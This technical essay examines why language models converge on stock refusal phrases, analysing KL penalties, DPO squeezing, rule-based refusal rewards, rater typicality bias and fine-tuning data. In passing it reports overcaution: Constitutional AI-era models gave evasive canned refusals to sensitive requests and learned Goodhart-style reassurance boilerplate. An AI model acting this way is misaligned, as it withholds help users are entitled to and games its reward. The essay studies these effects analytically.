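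It is unclear whether the effect should be stronger or weaker for refusals. The reward does not oppose the narrowing, because a model loses no reward by forgetting one way of refusing, whereas it would fail some problems if it forgot a way of solving equations. On the other hand, SFT already makes many models refuse most harmful prompts. If the reward depends only on whether the model refused, few groups will mix refusals with compliance, so GRPO will make few updates that could favour one phrase. The argument hardly applies to Olmo 3, because its reinforcement-learning mix has no safety category.

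### When the model cannot fit the target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the argument more carefully, explaining how a small β can lead to collapse even when the target is varied. It analyses rewards of 1 for a valid reply and 0 for an invalid one. A judge that checks only whether a model refused a harmful request would give such rewards.

Every policy that gives only valid replies earns the maximum reward, however varied those replies are. The KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the target T approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its invalid replies removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to total 100%. If the reference model gives refusals A, B and C in the ratio 3:2:1, the filtered model does too. In theory, a tiny β should therefore produce a model that always refuses and keeps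 the full variety of the reference model's refusals.

The problem arises when the network cannot represent the filtered model. With a binary reward, the average reward is μ, the probability of a valid reply, so the objective is μ minus β times the KL from the reference model. Suppose the network can represent two policies, a varied one with μ = 0.90 and a KL of 0.5, and one that has memorised a single refusal, with μ = 0.99 and a KL of 3. At β = 0.1 the varied policy scores 0.85 and the memorised refusal 0.69. At β = 0.01 the scores are 0.895 and 0.96, so the memorised refusal now scores higher. When β is small enough, a small advantage in validity outweighs any loss of variety.

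Memorised replies tend to have this advantage because they are easy to learn. The network only has to make each next word of the reply very likely. Matching the filtered model requires the right probabilities at every point where valid and invalid replies diverge, and for some checkers, a model that writes one word at a time provably cannot do this.

Dymetman illustrates the mechanism with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 are valid, and the base model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The policy can use only the middle symbol to choose the last, so it cannot directly match the first. It can still produce valid sequences by repeating one symbol throughout.

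| β | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of cases |

The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the other six valid sequences, but the policy gives them almost none once β is 0.2 or lower. Dymetman found the policy of the same limited kind with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model. It kept far more of the variety, but only 39% of its sequences were valid. At that rate, a model that is supposed to refuse would comply with about six in ten harmful requests.

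Collapse can also occur when the policy can fit the target. Dymetman repeated the exercise with a policy whose last symbol could depend on both earlier ones, so it could represent the filtered model exactly. With a very small β, training still ended near a single sequence, because the steep early gain in validity pushed the policy there before it could get close to the filtered model. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. As with refusals A, B and C, the outcome depended on the path of training as well as the optimum.

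Dymetman calls the link between small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. In refusals, collapse might appear in the opening words. A reply that begins "I can't" nearly always goes on to refuse, whereas one that begins "It's important to note that" may end in instructions. A model can refuse reliably by controlling just the two words "I can't", but with the other opening it must control many later choices as well. A small β could therefore favour refusals that are clear from the first words, which would fit the "I can't" openings of Llama 3.1. This is a conjecture, and imitating examples that begin with "I can't" would produce the same openings.

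### How rejecting one reply can favour the likeliest

When DPO pushes a rejected reply down, the softmax function determines where its probability goes. Let pᵢ be the probability of option i at some point in a reply. If a gradient step of size η lowers the log-probability of a rejected option r, the logits change like this:

Rejected option: zᵣ falls by η · (1 − pᵣ)

Every other option: zᵢ rises by η · pᵢ

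The other options rise in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely one rises the most. The table shows one step with η = 1, first for a rejected option that was fairly likely and then for one that was already unlikely.

| | A | B | C | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely rejected option, before | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| After | 54% | 22% | 10% | 14% |
| Unlikely rejected option, before | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
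| After | 80% | 14% | 6% | 0.2% |

In the upper example, A gains most of the probability that the rejected option loses, and B and C lose nothing. In the lower example, the rejected option has only one percentage point to lose, but A gains ten, almost all of them from B and C, which the step was not meant to penalise.

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in 2024. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states that the most likely option, apart from the rejected one, is guaranteed to gain probability. The other options tend to lose more when the rejected one was less likely to begin with.

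A DPO pair also contains a preferred reply. If both replies were options at the same point, the changes to all the other logits would cancel exactly, and DPO would only raise the preferred option's logit and lower the rejected one's. But replies are sequences of words, and after they diverge, DPO pushes down the rejected reply's words in contexts that the preferred reply never reaches, so nothing there offsets the squeeze. Since a network uses the same parameters in every context, the effect can spread to other replies.

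DPO's loss weakens the push once a pair is in the right order, but only slowly. If β is 0.1, the preferred reply is as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply has become 22,000 times less likely, the push is still 54% as strong as at the start. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to this excess push against "easy" rejected replies, not to preference training as such.

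The pattern also appears in real training. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked the average log-probability of several kinds of reply to 500 coding prompts. SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred code. DPO lowered it for every kind of reply tracked, including the preferred code, and lowered it most for the rejected code and its close variants. The study attributes the fall to the squeezing effect, in which the lost probability goes to whichever output was already most likely.

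This is the strongest argument that DPO narrows the wording of refusals. After SFT, a compliant reply to a harmful prompt is often already improbable. As in the lower example in the table, training on a pair that rejects such a reply therefore does little to make the model safer, but it could move probability from the rarer refusals to the most common one, even if no labeller prefers the common phrase.

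### When DPO made models refuse less

An experiment with refusals had a different outcome. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen the refusals of two models that were already moderately safe, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had each model write two replies to each of a set of harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled the replies, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both replies were of the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals.

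DPO on these pairs reduced the share of training prompts that Gemma refused from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the share that Llama refused from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on test prompts were similar. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a competing goal of helpfulness cannot explain the drops.

Razin and colleagues call the underlying phenomenon likelihood displacement. Training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, as intended, but also makes the preferred reply less likely. They reproduced it with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

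Their explanation starts from the fact that a real network cannot adjust each logit separately. It computes a word's logit by multiplying an internal state by that word's vector, and similar words tend to have similar vectors. Training on a pair of words moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. For "No" and "Never", this subtraction cancels much of what the vectors share, presumably including negation, and the remainder may point towards "Yes". For whole replies, the risk depends on how similar the network's internal states are when it processes each reply, and pairs of refusals tended to score high on the researchers' measure of this similarity.

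This complicates the squeezing argument. Before training, both models refused most of the prompts, so the likeliest reply to most of them was presumably a refusal. If probability simply moved to the likeliest reply, DPO should have produced more refusals, and more uniform ones. Instead, much of the probability moved from refusals to other kinds of reply. The softmax calculation treats options as independent, but in a real network the relations between their internal representations also help determine which replies gain probability. Razin and colleagues measured how often the models refused, but not how they worded their refusals, so the remaining refusals could have become either more or less uniform.

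The drop in refusal rates depended on the choice of pairs. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar replies, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss, so that the model also imitated the preferred replies, prevented the drop too but raised refusal rates less. Human-labelled replies from a varied set of models caused no displacement. These conditions limit how far the result applies to newer recipes. In Olmo 3's recipe, for example, many pairs contrast a reply from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller model, and such replies are probably less alike than two samples from the same model.

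Later methods reduce the downward pressure on rejected replies. *MaPPO* (2025) does this using prior knowledge about the replies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that pushing down rejected replies is a normal part of learning from preferences and does harm only when those replies are already extremely unlikely, so it weakens the gradient in those cases. Both methods target the squeezing effect without switching from reverse to forward KL. The squeezing effect is therefore a separate problem from mode-seeking, and evidence for one does not support the other.

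## The view that the reward asks for uniform wording

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that models often lose variety because the target itself is narrow. On the argument about the optimiser, by contrast, uniform refusals are an accident of training. If refusals B and C deserve as much reward as refusal A, a model that drops them has missed its target. But a flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either KL, so variety depends on how many peaks the target has. Developers determine that number, usually without meaning to, when they choose the reward, the reference model and β.

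GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the conference version of the paper, add that the KL penalty both helps to shape the target and determines which divergence from it training minimises. Under common settings, such as a small β, either a forward or a reverse KL penalty tends to produce a target concentrated on one kind of high-reward reply, and a better training algorithm would only reach that target more reliably. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards uniformity to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

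### The ratio between two replies

The argument rests on a formula for how much likelier one reply is than another in the target T. Dividing the target probability of reply y₁ by that of reply y₂ cancels Z(x) and leaves:

T(y₁ | x) / T(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log[T(y₁ | x) / T(y₂ | x)] = log[π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β

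The first term is the preference that the reference model already had. The second is the reward gap divided by β.

When the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the two replies keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore never helps a rare refusal catch up with a common one that earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse if the original ratio was very uneven, since they call a target diverse only when every high-reward reply has a high probability. That is a demanding standard for refusals, because if the SFT model uses one phrase 99% of the time and the target does too, the target counts as collapsed even though preference training has left the variety of wording unchanged.

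When the reference probabilities are equal, the ratio is exp(reward gap / β). With a reward gap of 0.1, the better-rewarded reply is 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it is more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Only the gap relative to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

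The two terms can also favor different replies. After training, a reply with a higher reward is as likely as one that was more likely under the reference policy when the reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two peaks. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference policy. By the formula, the two peaks should be equally likely at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's more likely peak did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

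### A small bonus for one refusal

Suppose for some harmful prompt the reference model gives refusal A with probability 0.30, B with 0.15 and C with 0.05, and complies with probability 0.50. The reward is 1 for any refusal and 0 for compliance. At β = 0.1, the target complies about once in 22,000 replies, and the refusals stay in the ratio 6:3:1. The table shows how each refusal's share of all refusals changes when one of them gets a slightly higher reward.

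| Bonus | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.2 for A | 0.1 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.2 for A | 0.05 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 for C | 0.1 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.2 for C | 0.05 | 9% | 5% | 86% |

A bonus one fifth the size of the reward for refusing is enough to turn a varied set of refusals into a nearly fixed phrase. The last two rows show that the phrase can be one the model seldom used before. A forward KL penalty would not prevent this, because *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum under forward KL also concentrates on the best-rewarded strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

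Exact ties are natural when the reward comes from a pass-or-fail check, but a learned reward model scores on a continuous scale, so two refusals with the same meaning will seldom get exactly the same score. With a small β, even random differences between scores could make a model repeat itself on one prompt. They would not produce a stock refusal, because refusal A would score highest for one request and refusal C for the next. A phrase will recur across many requests only if that phrase, or that kind of phrase, gets a bonus nearly every time.

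### Raters' liking for familiar text

Human raters are one possible source of such a bonus. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and to think it truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate replies for preference training share this tendency, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as:

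r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x) + ε(x)

Here u is the true usefulness of the reply, and ε is noise. The log-probability under a base model stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. If the same base model serves as the reference model, putting this reward into the formula for the target gives:

T(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution. If refusals A, B and C are equally useful, familiarity alone determines which gets the highest reward. When α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio 6:3:1 becomes 36:9:1, so A's share rises from 60% to 78%. Halving β raises γ to 3 and A's share to 89%.

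*Verbalized Sampling* ran its test on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and estimated α, the amount a reply's predictability added to its helpfulness rating. Raters preferred the more predictable reply when both were rated equally correct. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 Base did.

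This finding does not by itself explain stock refusals. The pairs were not chosen to contain refusals. The fitted α applies to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so inserting 0.57 would not give a reliable γ. When the reference model is the SFT model, as it usually is, the bias favours whichever refusal is most predictable in ordinary text, even if SFT has made a different one common. A general preference for familiar English also does not explain why refusals open differently from one developer to the next.

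Developers increasingly use models as judges, so the judges' preferences matter too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of other models' stories. The writing became more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the final Zephyr model's stories were 24% less surprising per token than those of Zephyr's own base model. Training hardly changed how the models judged pairs of stories. By the researchers' best estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although growth of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. These were small models judging fiction, but the result gives some reason to doubt that training a judge strengthens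 its typicality bias.

### Rewards for curt and evasive replies

A reward can also narrow the wording indirectly, by favouring refusals that give no reason and offer no other help. These contain little beyond "I can't answer that", whatever the request was, so there is little to vary.

Zheng and colleagues examined whether reward models favour refusals of this kind. They scored five strategies with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. The strategies were direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to a related topic, partial compliance (general information without an open refusal) and full compliance. They used 45 queries that looked harmless and 440 that looked harmful, and presented each in three versions: alone, with a harmless motive and with a malicious motive.

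A malicious motive changed most models' scores. On the harmless-looking queries, the scores shifted sharply from favoring full and partial compliance to favoring direct and explained refusals, and several models ranked direct refusal first. Of the ways to withhold an answer, partial compliance often ranked lowest, although users liked it best. Rankings varied between models, and on the harmful-looking queries two models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

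A developer who trained against one of the reward models that score direct refusals higher would reward curtness. It is hard to tell how strongly, because Zheng and colleagues standardised the scores within each model, which preserves the order of the strategies but not the size of the gaps relative to β. They compared strategies, so their results do not show whether any reward model scores "I can't assist with that" higher than "I won't help with that".

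Human raters have rewarded curtness too. Anthropic (2023) wrote that crowdworkers often reward evasive responses to unethical requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the same company, gives a likely reason. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmless of two replies, and an evasive reply is completely harmless. Models trained on those choices often gave canned responses such as "I can't answer that" when a conversation turned to a sensitive subject. For later comparison tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a reply that explained the problem over an evasive one. Under these instructions, the older kind of model scored worse on harmlessness in the later stages of its training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive.

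This fits the reward explanation well. The same evasive sentence can answer any sensitive request, so a preference for evasion rewards one phrase across many prompts. The behaviour also apparently increased as training went on.

The paper introduced a method that replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a model that applied written principles. The resulting models were almost never evasive, but those trained for too long developed a different kind of boilerplate. They told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. These replies are not refusals, and they come from 2022 models, but they show that a stock phrase can spread when a model provides the reward. The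 researchers call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it.

One of their remedies fits the ratio formula. When the judging model reasoned step by step before it chose, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. In the usual model of preferences, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a 60% preference to a gap of only 0.41. Limiting the preferences therefore shrinks the reward gaps, much as a larger β would. The researchers also rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies and used 16 principles instead of one. They judged the improvement in variety by reading samples and did not measure it.

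### Written rules for refusals

Some developers deliberately reward a particular form of refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at OpenAI in which written rules became part of the reward. For requests like those for malware, the rules call for a "hard refusal" consisting of a brief apology and a statement of inability to comply. Extra content and references to a policy count against the reply, and language that is judgmental toward the user makes it unacceptable. For requests about self-harm, the rules call instead for a "soft refusal" that acknowledges the user's feelings.

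A grader model takes a list of simple statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, and estimates the probability that each is true. The total reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues used a loss that is zero only if the total reward for a better reply is at least 1 higher than for a worse one. In the example with refusals A, B and C, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 would multiply the ratio of the preferred refusal's probability to another's by about 22,000.

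Mu and colleagues simplified the rules for the experiments, but GPT-4o's refusals match them closely, since most apologise and give no reason.

Mu and colleagues trained several versions of a model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They varied both the example refusals in SFT and the reward, so the effects of the two can be compared. The table shows the share of replies that had the ideal form on 565 prompts calling for a hard refusal.

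| Example refusals in SFT | Reward in PPO | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helpfulness | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Written by a model | Helpfulness | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| None | Helpfulness and rules | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| Written by a model | Helpfulness and rules | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| Supplied by annotators | Helpfulness and annotators' safety ratings | 53.9% | 93.8% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that the reward controls the form of refusals. In the second row, SFT taught the ideal form and PPO with a helpfulness reward erased it, although the model was still somewhat safer than one with no safety training. In the third row, the model had seen no example refusals in SFT, and the rules alone brought the share to 61.7%. The annotators behind the last row had similar instructions, which were to give a perfect hard refusal 7 out of 7 and mark down refusals that were too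 long.

One weakness of the measure is that Mu and colleagues used the same kind of grader for training and evaluation, though on different prompts. Another is that a reply that complies counts as a failure, so part of each rise may reflect more refusals rather than better-formed ones. PPO for the first model also included no safety prompts. These problems would not easily explain a fall from 56.2% to zero.

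In another pair of runs, the researchers set the weights by hand. An ideal refusal earned 1, one with a minor style flaw earned 1/3, and a reply containing forbidden material earned −1. With these values, only 2.9% of replies had the ideal form. Multiplying all these values by ten raised the share to 67.5%. In the ratio formula, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. But the helpfulness score kept its original scale in these runs, so the larger values also increased the rules' weight relative to helpfulness.

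Many differently worded refusals could have the ideal form, with an apology and a statement of inability. But the few samples that Mu and colleagues print suggest that the wording narrowed too. When asked for malicious code and then for instructions to build a bomb, the model trained on annotators' ratings replied both times, "Sorry, but I can't help you with that," and the model trained with the rules replied both times, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." Two prompts prove little, but both phrases satisfy the rules, so in these examples the rules can explain why each model apologised briefly and stopped, but not why the two models settled on different words. That difference must have come from the reference model, the helpfulness score or the course of training.

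Other rubrics also rank forms of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a severity scale from 1 to 5 for a judge model. A clear "can't" or "won't" with little explanation scores 3, a refusal that relies on policy scores 4 and one that scolds the user scores 5. Training a model to refuse with the lowest severity would favour plain refusals over preachy ones, and partial answers or safe alternatives over both.

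### The case for a uniform refusal

Developers have reasons to want uniform refusals. Mu and colleagues point out that when instructions are vague, annotators rely on their own judgement, and the model learns their habits. In one of their experiments, some annotators judging replies to people thinking of self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. A short refusal makes such mistakes less likely and leaves no room for a lecture.

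Uniform wording is also easy to check. Mu and colleagues found that models answer narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, more accurately than they apply a long policy. With the largest grader, the combined reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one in only 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, compared with 1.52% for prompts the model should answer. When the policy changes, the developer can edit a rule without collecting new ratings.

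OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a broader case for consistency. The Model Spec is the company's public document on how its models should behave. A model rarely knows who a user is or what they intend, and OpenAI argues that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts and makes the model's behaviour easier to understand. A public rule also lets people tell whether an odd reply is a mistake or a deliberate choice. The Model Spec includes sample replies that show the desired style.

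This is a good argument for making the same decision about similar requests, and perhaps for keeping the same tone, but not for using the same sentence. A model could refuse every request for malware, apologise each time and never moralise, and still use hundreds of different sentences. Identical wording looks more like a by-product of rules that favour brevity than something a developer needs.

OpenAI's aims have also moved away from the curt refusal. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) refers to categories that require "refusal or safe completion", and the reward that Yuan and colleagues describe for GPT-5 gives little credit to a reply that only declines. Refusals without a reason became much rarer between GPT-4o and GPT-5, as the reward explanation would predict, although much else changed between the two models. OpenAI also warns that training can lag behind the Model Spec or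 teach habits that conflict with it, so a model's refusal style is weak evidence that somebody chose it.

### Training that stops short of the target

The ratio formula describes a perfectly trained model, and developers stop training long before that point. In the example with a bonus of 0.2 for refusal A and β = 0.1, the objective J is 0.560 for the reference model and 1.088 for the target. A policy that always refuses but keeps the refusals in the ratio 6:3:1 scores 1.051. It achieves 93% of the possible gain without narrowing its wording, so a model could improve greatly while hardly responding to the bonus.

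The more often a model already refuses after SFT, the more of the remaining reward depends on style. Suppose the reference model complies only 2% of the time and its refusals have the same ratio. Refusing every time then brings 35% of the possible gain, and shifting towards A brings the other 65%.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that real training can also produce less variety than the target. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to generate a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1. Because the rewards were equal, the target kept the original model's ratio between the two numbers. Across a range of values of β, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer. In most runs this was 1, which the original model already favoured. The runs that ended on 2 reversed the original order, which the formula rules out for any β when the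 rewards are equal. The self-reinforcing process behind the optimiser explanation could have caused this reversal, but the reward could not.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) similarly distinguishes diversity lost because of a model's objective, which more preference data would not restore, from errors caused by learning from a limited sample. In the paper's SFT experiments, limited-sample errors left some models less varied than the target and others more varied. So a model that misses its target may be more or less uniform than the formula predicts.

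The formula's predictions about exact proportions are thus unreliable for any real model, but its main lesson about reward gaps does not depend on reaching the optimum. In the main experiments of Mu and colleagues, a single PPO pass over fewer than 6,000 safety prompts raised the share of ideal refusals from 53.9% to 93.8% in the model trained on annotators' ratings.

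## The view that the training examples supply the stock phrases

SFT trains a model to imitate example replies, so a stock refusal may be a phrase that the examples repeat. If 70% of the example refusals begin with "I'm sorry", a model that imitates them well will begin about 70% of its own refusals that way before preference training starts. The target distribution in preference training keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded replies, so those proportions carry over. Because developers use different examples, this view also easily explains why refusals open differently from one developer to the next, which the other two views have trouble doing.

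Some evidence from refusals directly supports this view. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained two models on template refusals, and both were reduced to almost a single reply. Mu and colleagues found that SFT taught a set form of refusal, which a later helpfulness reward erased. It is harder to show that the stock refusals of ordinary chatbots began this way, because that requires the training examples and a copy of the model from each stage. Most such comparisons concern other tasks.

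### The dispute over text-davinci-002

People blame preference training for lost variety partly because of a mistake about one OpenAI model. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who goes by janus, describes how little text-davinci-002 varied its answers. When asked whether bugs are real, the model repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to the question, often giving the next word a probability above 99%. It gave almost the same reply to similar questions, such as whether AIs are real. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same ending, that individuals must decide for themselves. The model used one template for many different questions, so these replies, though not refusals, are a closer parallel to stock refusals than most of the evidence on diversity.

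janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but corrected the post after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the work, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Such fine-tuning is a form of imitation, so a template answer had appeared without reinforcement learning.

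janus's first guess had in fact been that the model was overfitting to fine-tuning examples about controversial questions. janus gave this up because the model also kept ending a very different kind of text in the same way. The text was a comic story told by a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot, and the lawyer kept walking out. Such stories were unlikely to be among the examples. The follow-up tried part of the same story on davinci, an older model without this fine-tuning, and the lawyer left in six of ten continuations. It used a low temperature, which favours the likeliest ending, but the result still weakens the reason for rejecting the first guess.

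The follow-up also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On one prompt asking for a random number from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002 was strongly biased toward 97 and text-davinci-003 was not. But across four prompts, neither model's numbers were consistently more predictable than the base model's. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poetry was much less varied than text-davinci-002's, and that single-token probabilities would not reveal that a set of differently worded stories all end at a wedding. These tests suggest that fine-tuning on examples can remove variety without RLHF, but they do not show that RLHF preserves it.

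The source of the highly rated samples also matters. janus suspected that some came from models trained with RLHF, in which case fine-tuning would have copied a narrowness that preference training had already produced. The same could happen with refusals whenever one model writes the training examples for another. The examples would then explain why the new model uses a stock phrase, but not why the older model did.

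### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* has much better evidence on training stages, because the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 models from each stage. The study follows two lineages of 7-billion-parameter models, both trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The researchers tested the models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested topics. They sampled 16 replies per prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured the mean embedding distance between the replies. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers.

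The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The researchers attribute the contrast mainly to the training examples. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which cover a small part of the range of possible replies. The Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including three GPT models. DPO then had little variety left to remove from the Think models. The researchers say that when a model's distribution of replies is already concentrated, the preferred and rejected replies both lie close to its peak and the loss changes the model less.

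This is probably not the whole explanation. DPO removed about 11% of the diversity remaining after SFT in the Think model, but 37% in the Instruct model. The preference data also differed, since the Instruct set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

The figure of −38 for Instruct SFT is relative to the base model, but the Instruct model started from the Think model after SFT. That earlier round had cut average diversity to 38% of the base level, and Instruct SFT, on broader examples, raised it to 62%. This is what one would expect if SFT copies the variety of its examples. However, no run changed only the variety of the examples. The Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning, and retraining a collapsed model may restore some variety whatever the data.

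The two lineages ended with nearly the same diversity, which fits this view less well. The researchers conclude that the examples determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not the level it reaches, and that raising that level seems to require a different algorithm. Two lineages that share a base model and a first round of SFT are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Six other models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT, DPO or KL penalty, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. They also improved much less. They got between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, so much of their diversity may reflect how little the training changed them.

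Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one coding benchmark, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Measuring diversity on harmful prompts would raise the same problem. A base model can comply with a request in many ways, and a model that learns to refuse loses them all, so its replies become more alike even if its refusals are as varied as before. Researchers would have to compare only refusals to tell whether their wording had narrowed.

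The study's 15 tasks do not include refusal, and it compares replies to the same prompt, so it could not detect a phrase that recurs across many prompts. The narrowing it found also has a different pattern from stock phrases. In the next table, the meaning score is the mean embedding distance, and the word score is a length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Task | Meaning: base | Meaning: final Instruct | Words: base | Words: final Instruct |
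|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Contested topics | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| School mathematics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

On the first three tasks, the final model's replies to a prompt had much the same content but more varied wording. Base models tend to fall into loops, as davinci also did in the 2023 tests, and this may account for part of the rise in the word score. Even so, paraphrasing one idea is different from repeating one phrase, and the repeated wording of stock refusals is what needs explaining. Refusals of the same request share most of their meaning, so they would score as fairly uniform on a measure of meaning after any kind of training.

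### What the base model already prefers

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness of replies to the base model, before SFT. They first confirmed that replies are already alike after SFT. On 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 replies to each, the average similarity for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 0.790 after SFT, 0.822 after DPO and 0.831 at the end of training. The prompts with the most uniform replies after SFT nearly always had the most uniform replies later too.

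They then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they tested. The trained model still tended to call time a river and doubt a shadow, and on average the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of 100 samples. Adding a single example that used the most common image raised the average to 69%. Adding a single implausible example, such as one that called time a sandwich, did not teach the model to use the new image. Base models showed similar tendencies without any fine-tuning. When the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help", the Llama base model called time a river in 87% of samples, and the Olmo 3 base model called it a thief in 85%.

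Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their results limit how far this applies to stock refusals, which by definition recur. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training set, the model learned it. Seven copies are less than 1% of that set, whereas safety prompts make up about 5% of the SFT mix for Olmo 3 Instruct. The comparison is rough, because the model went through the small dataset 14 times and not every safety prompt calls for a refusal. Still, a model should learn a phrase that thousands of examples share, even if the base model would never have produced it.

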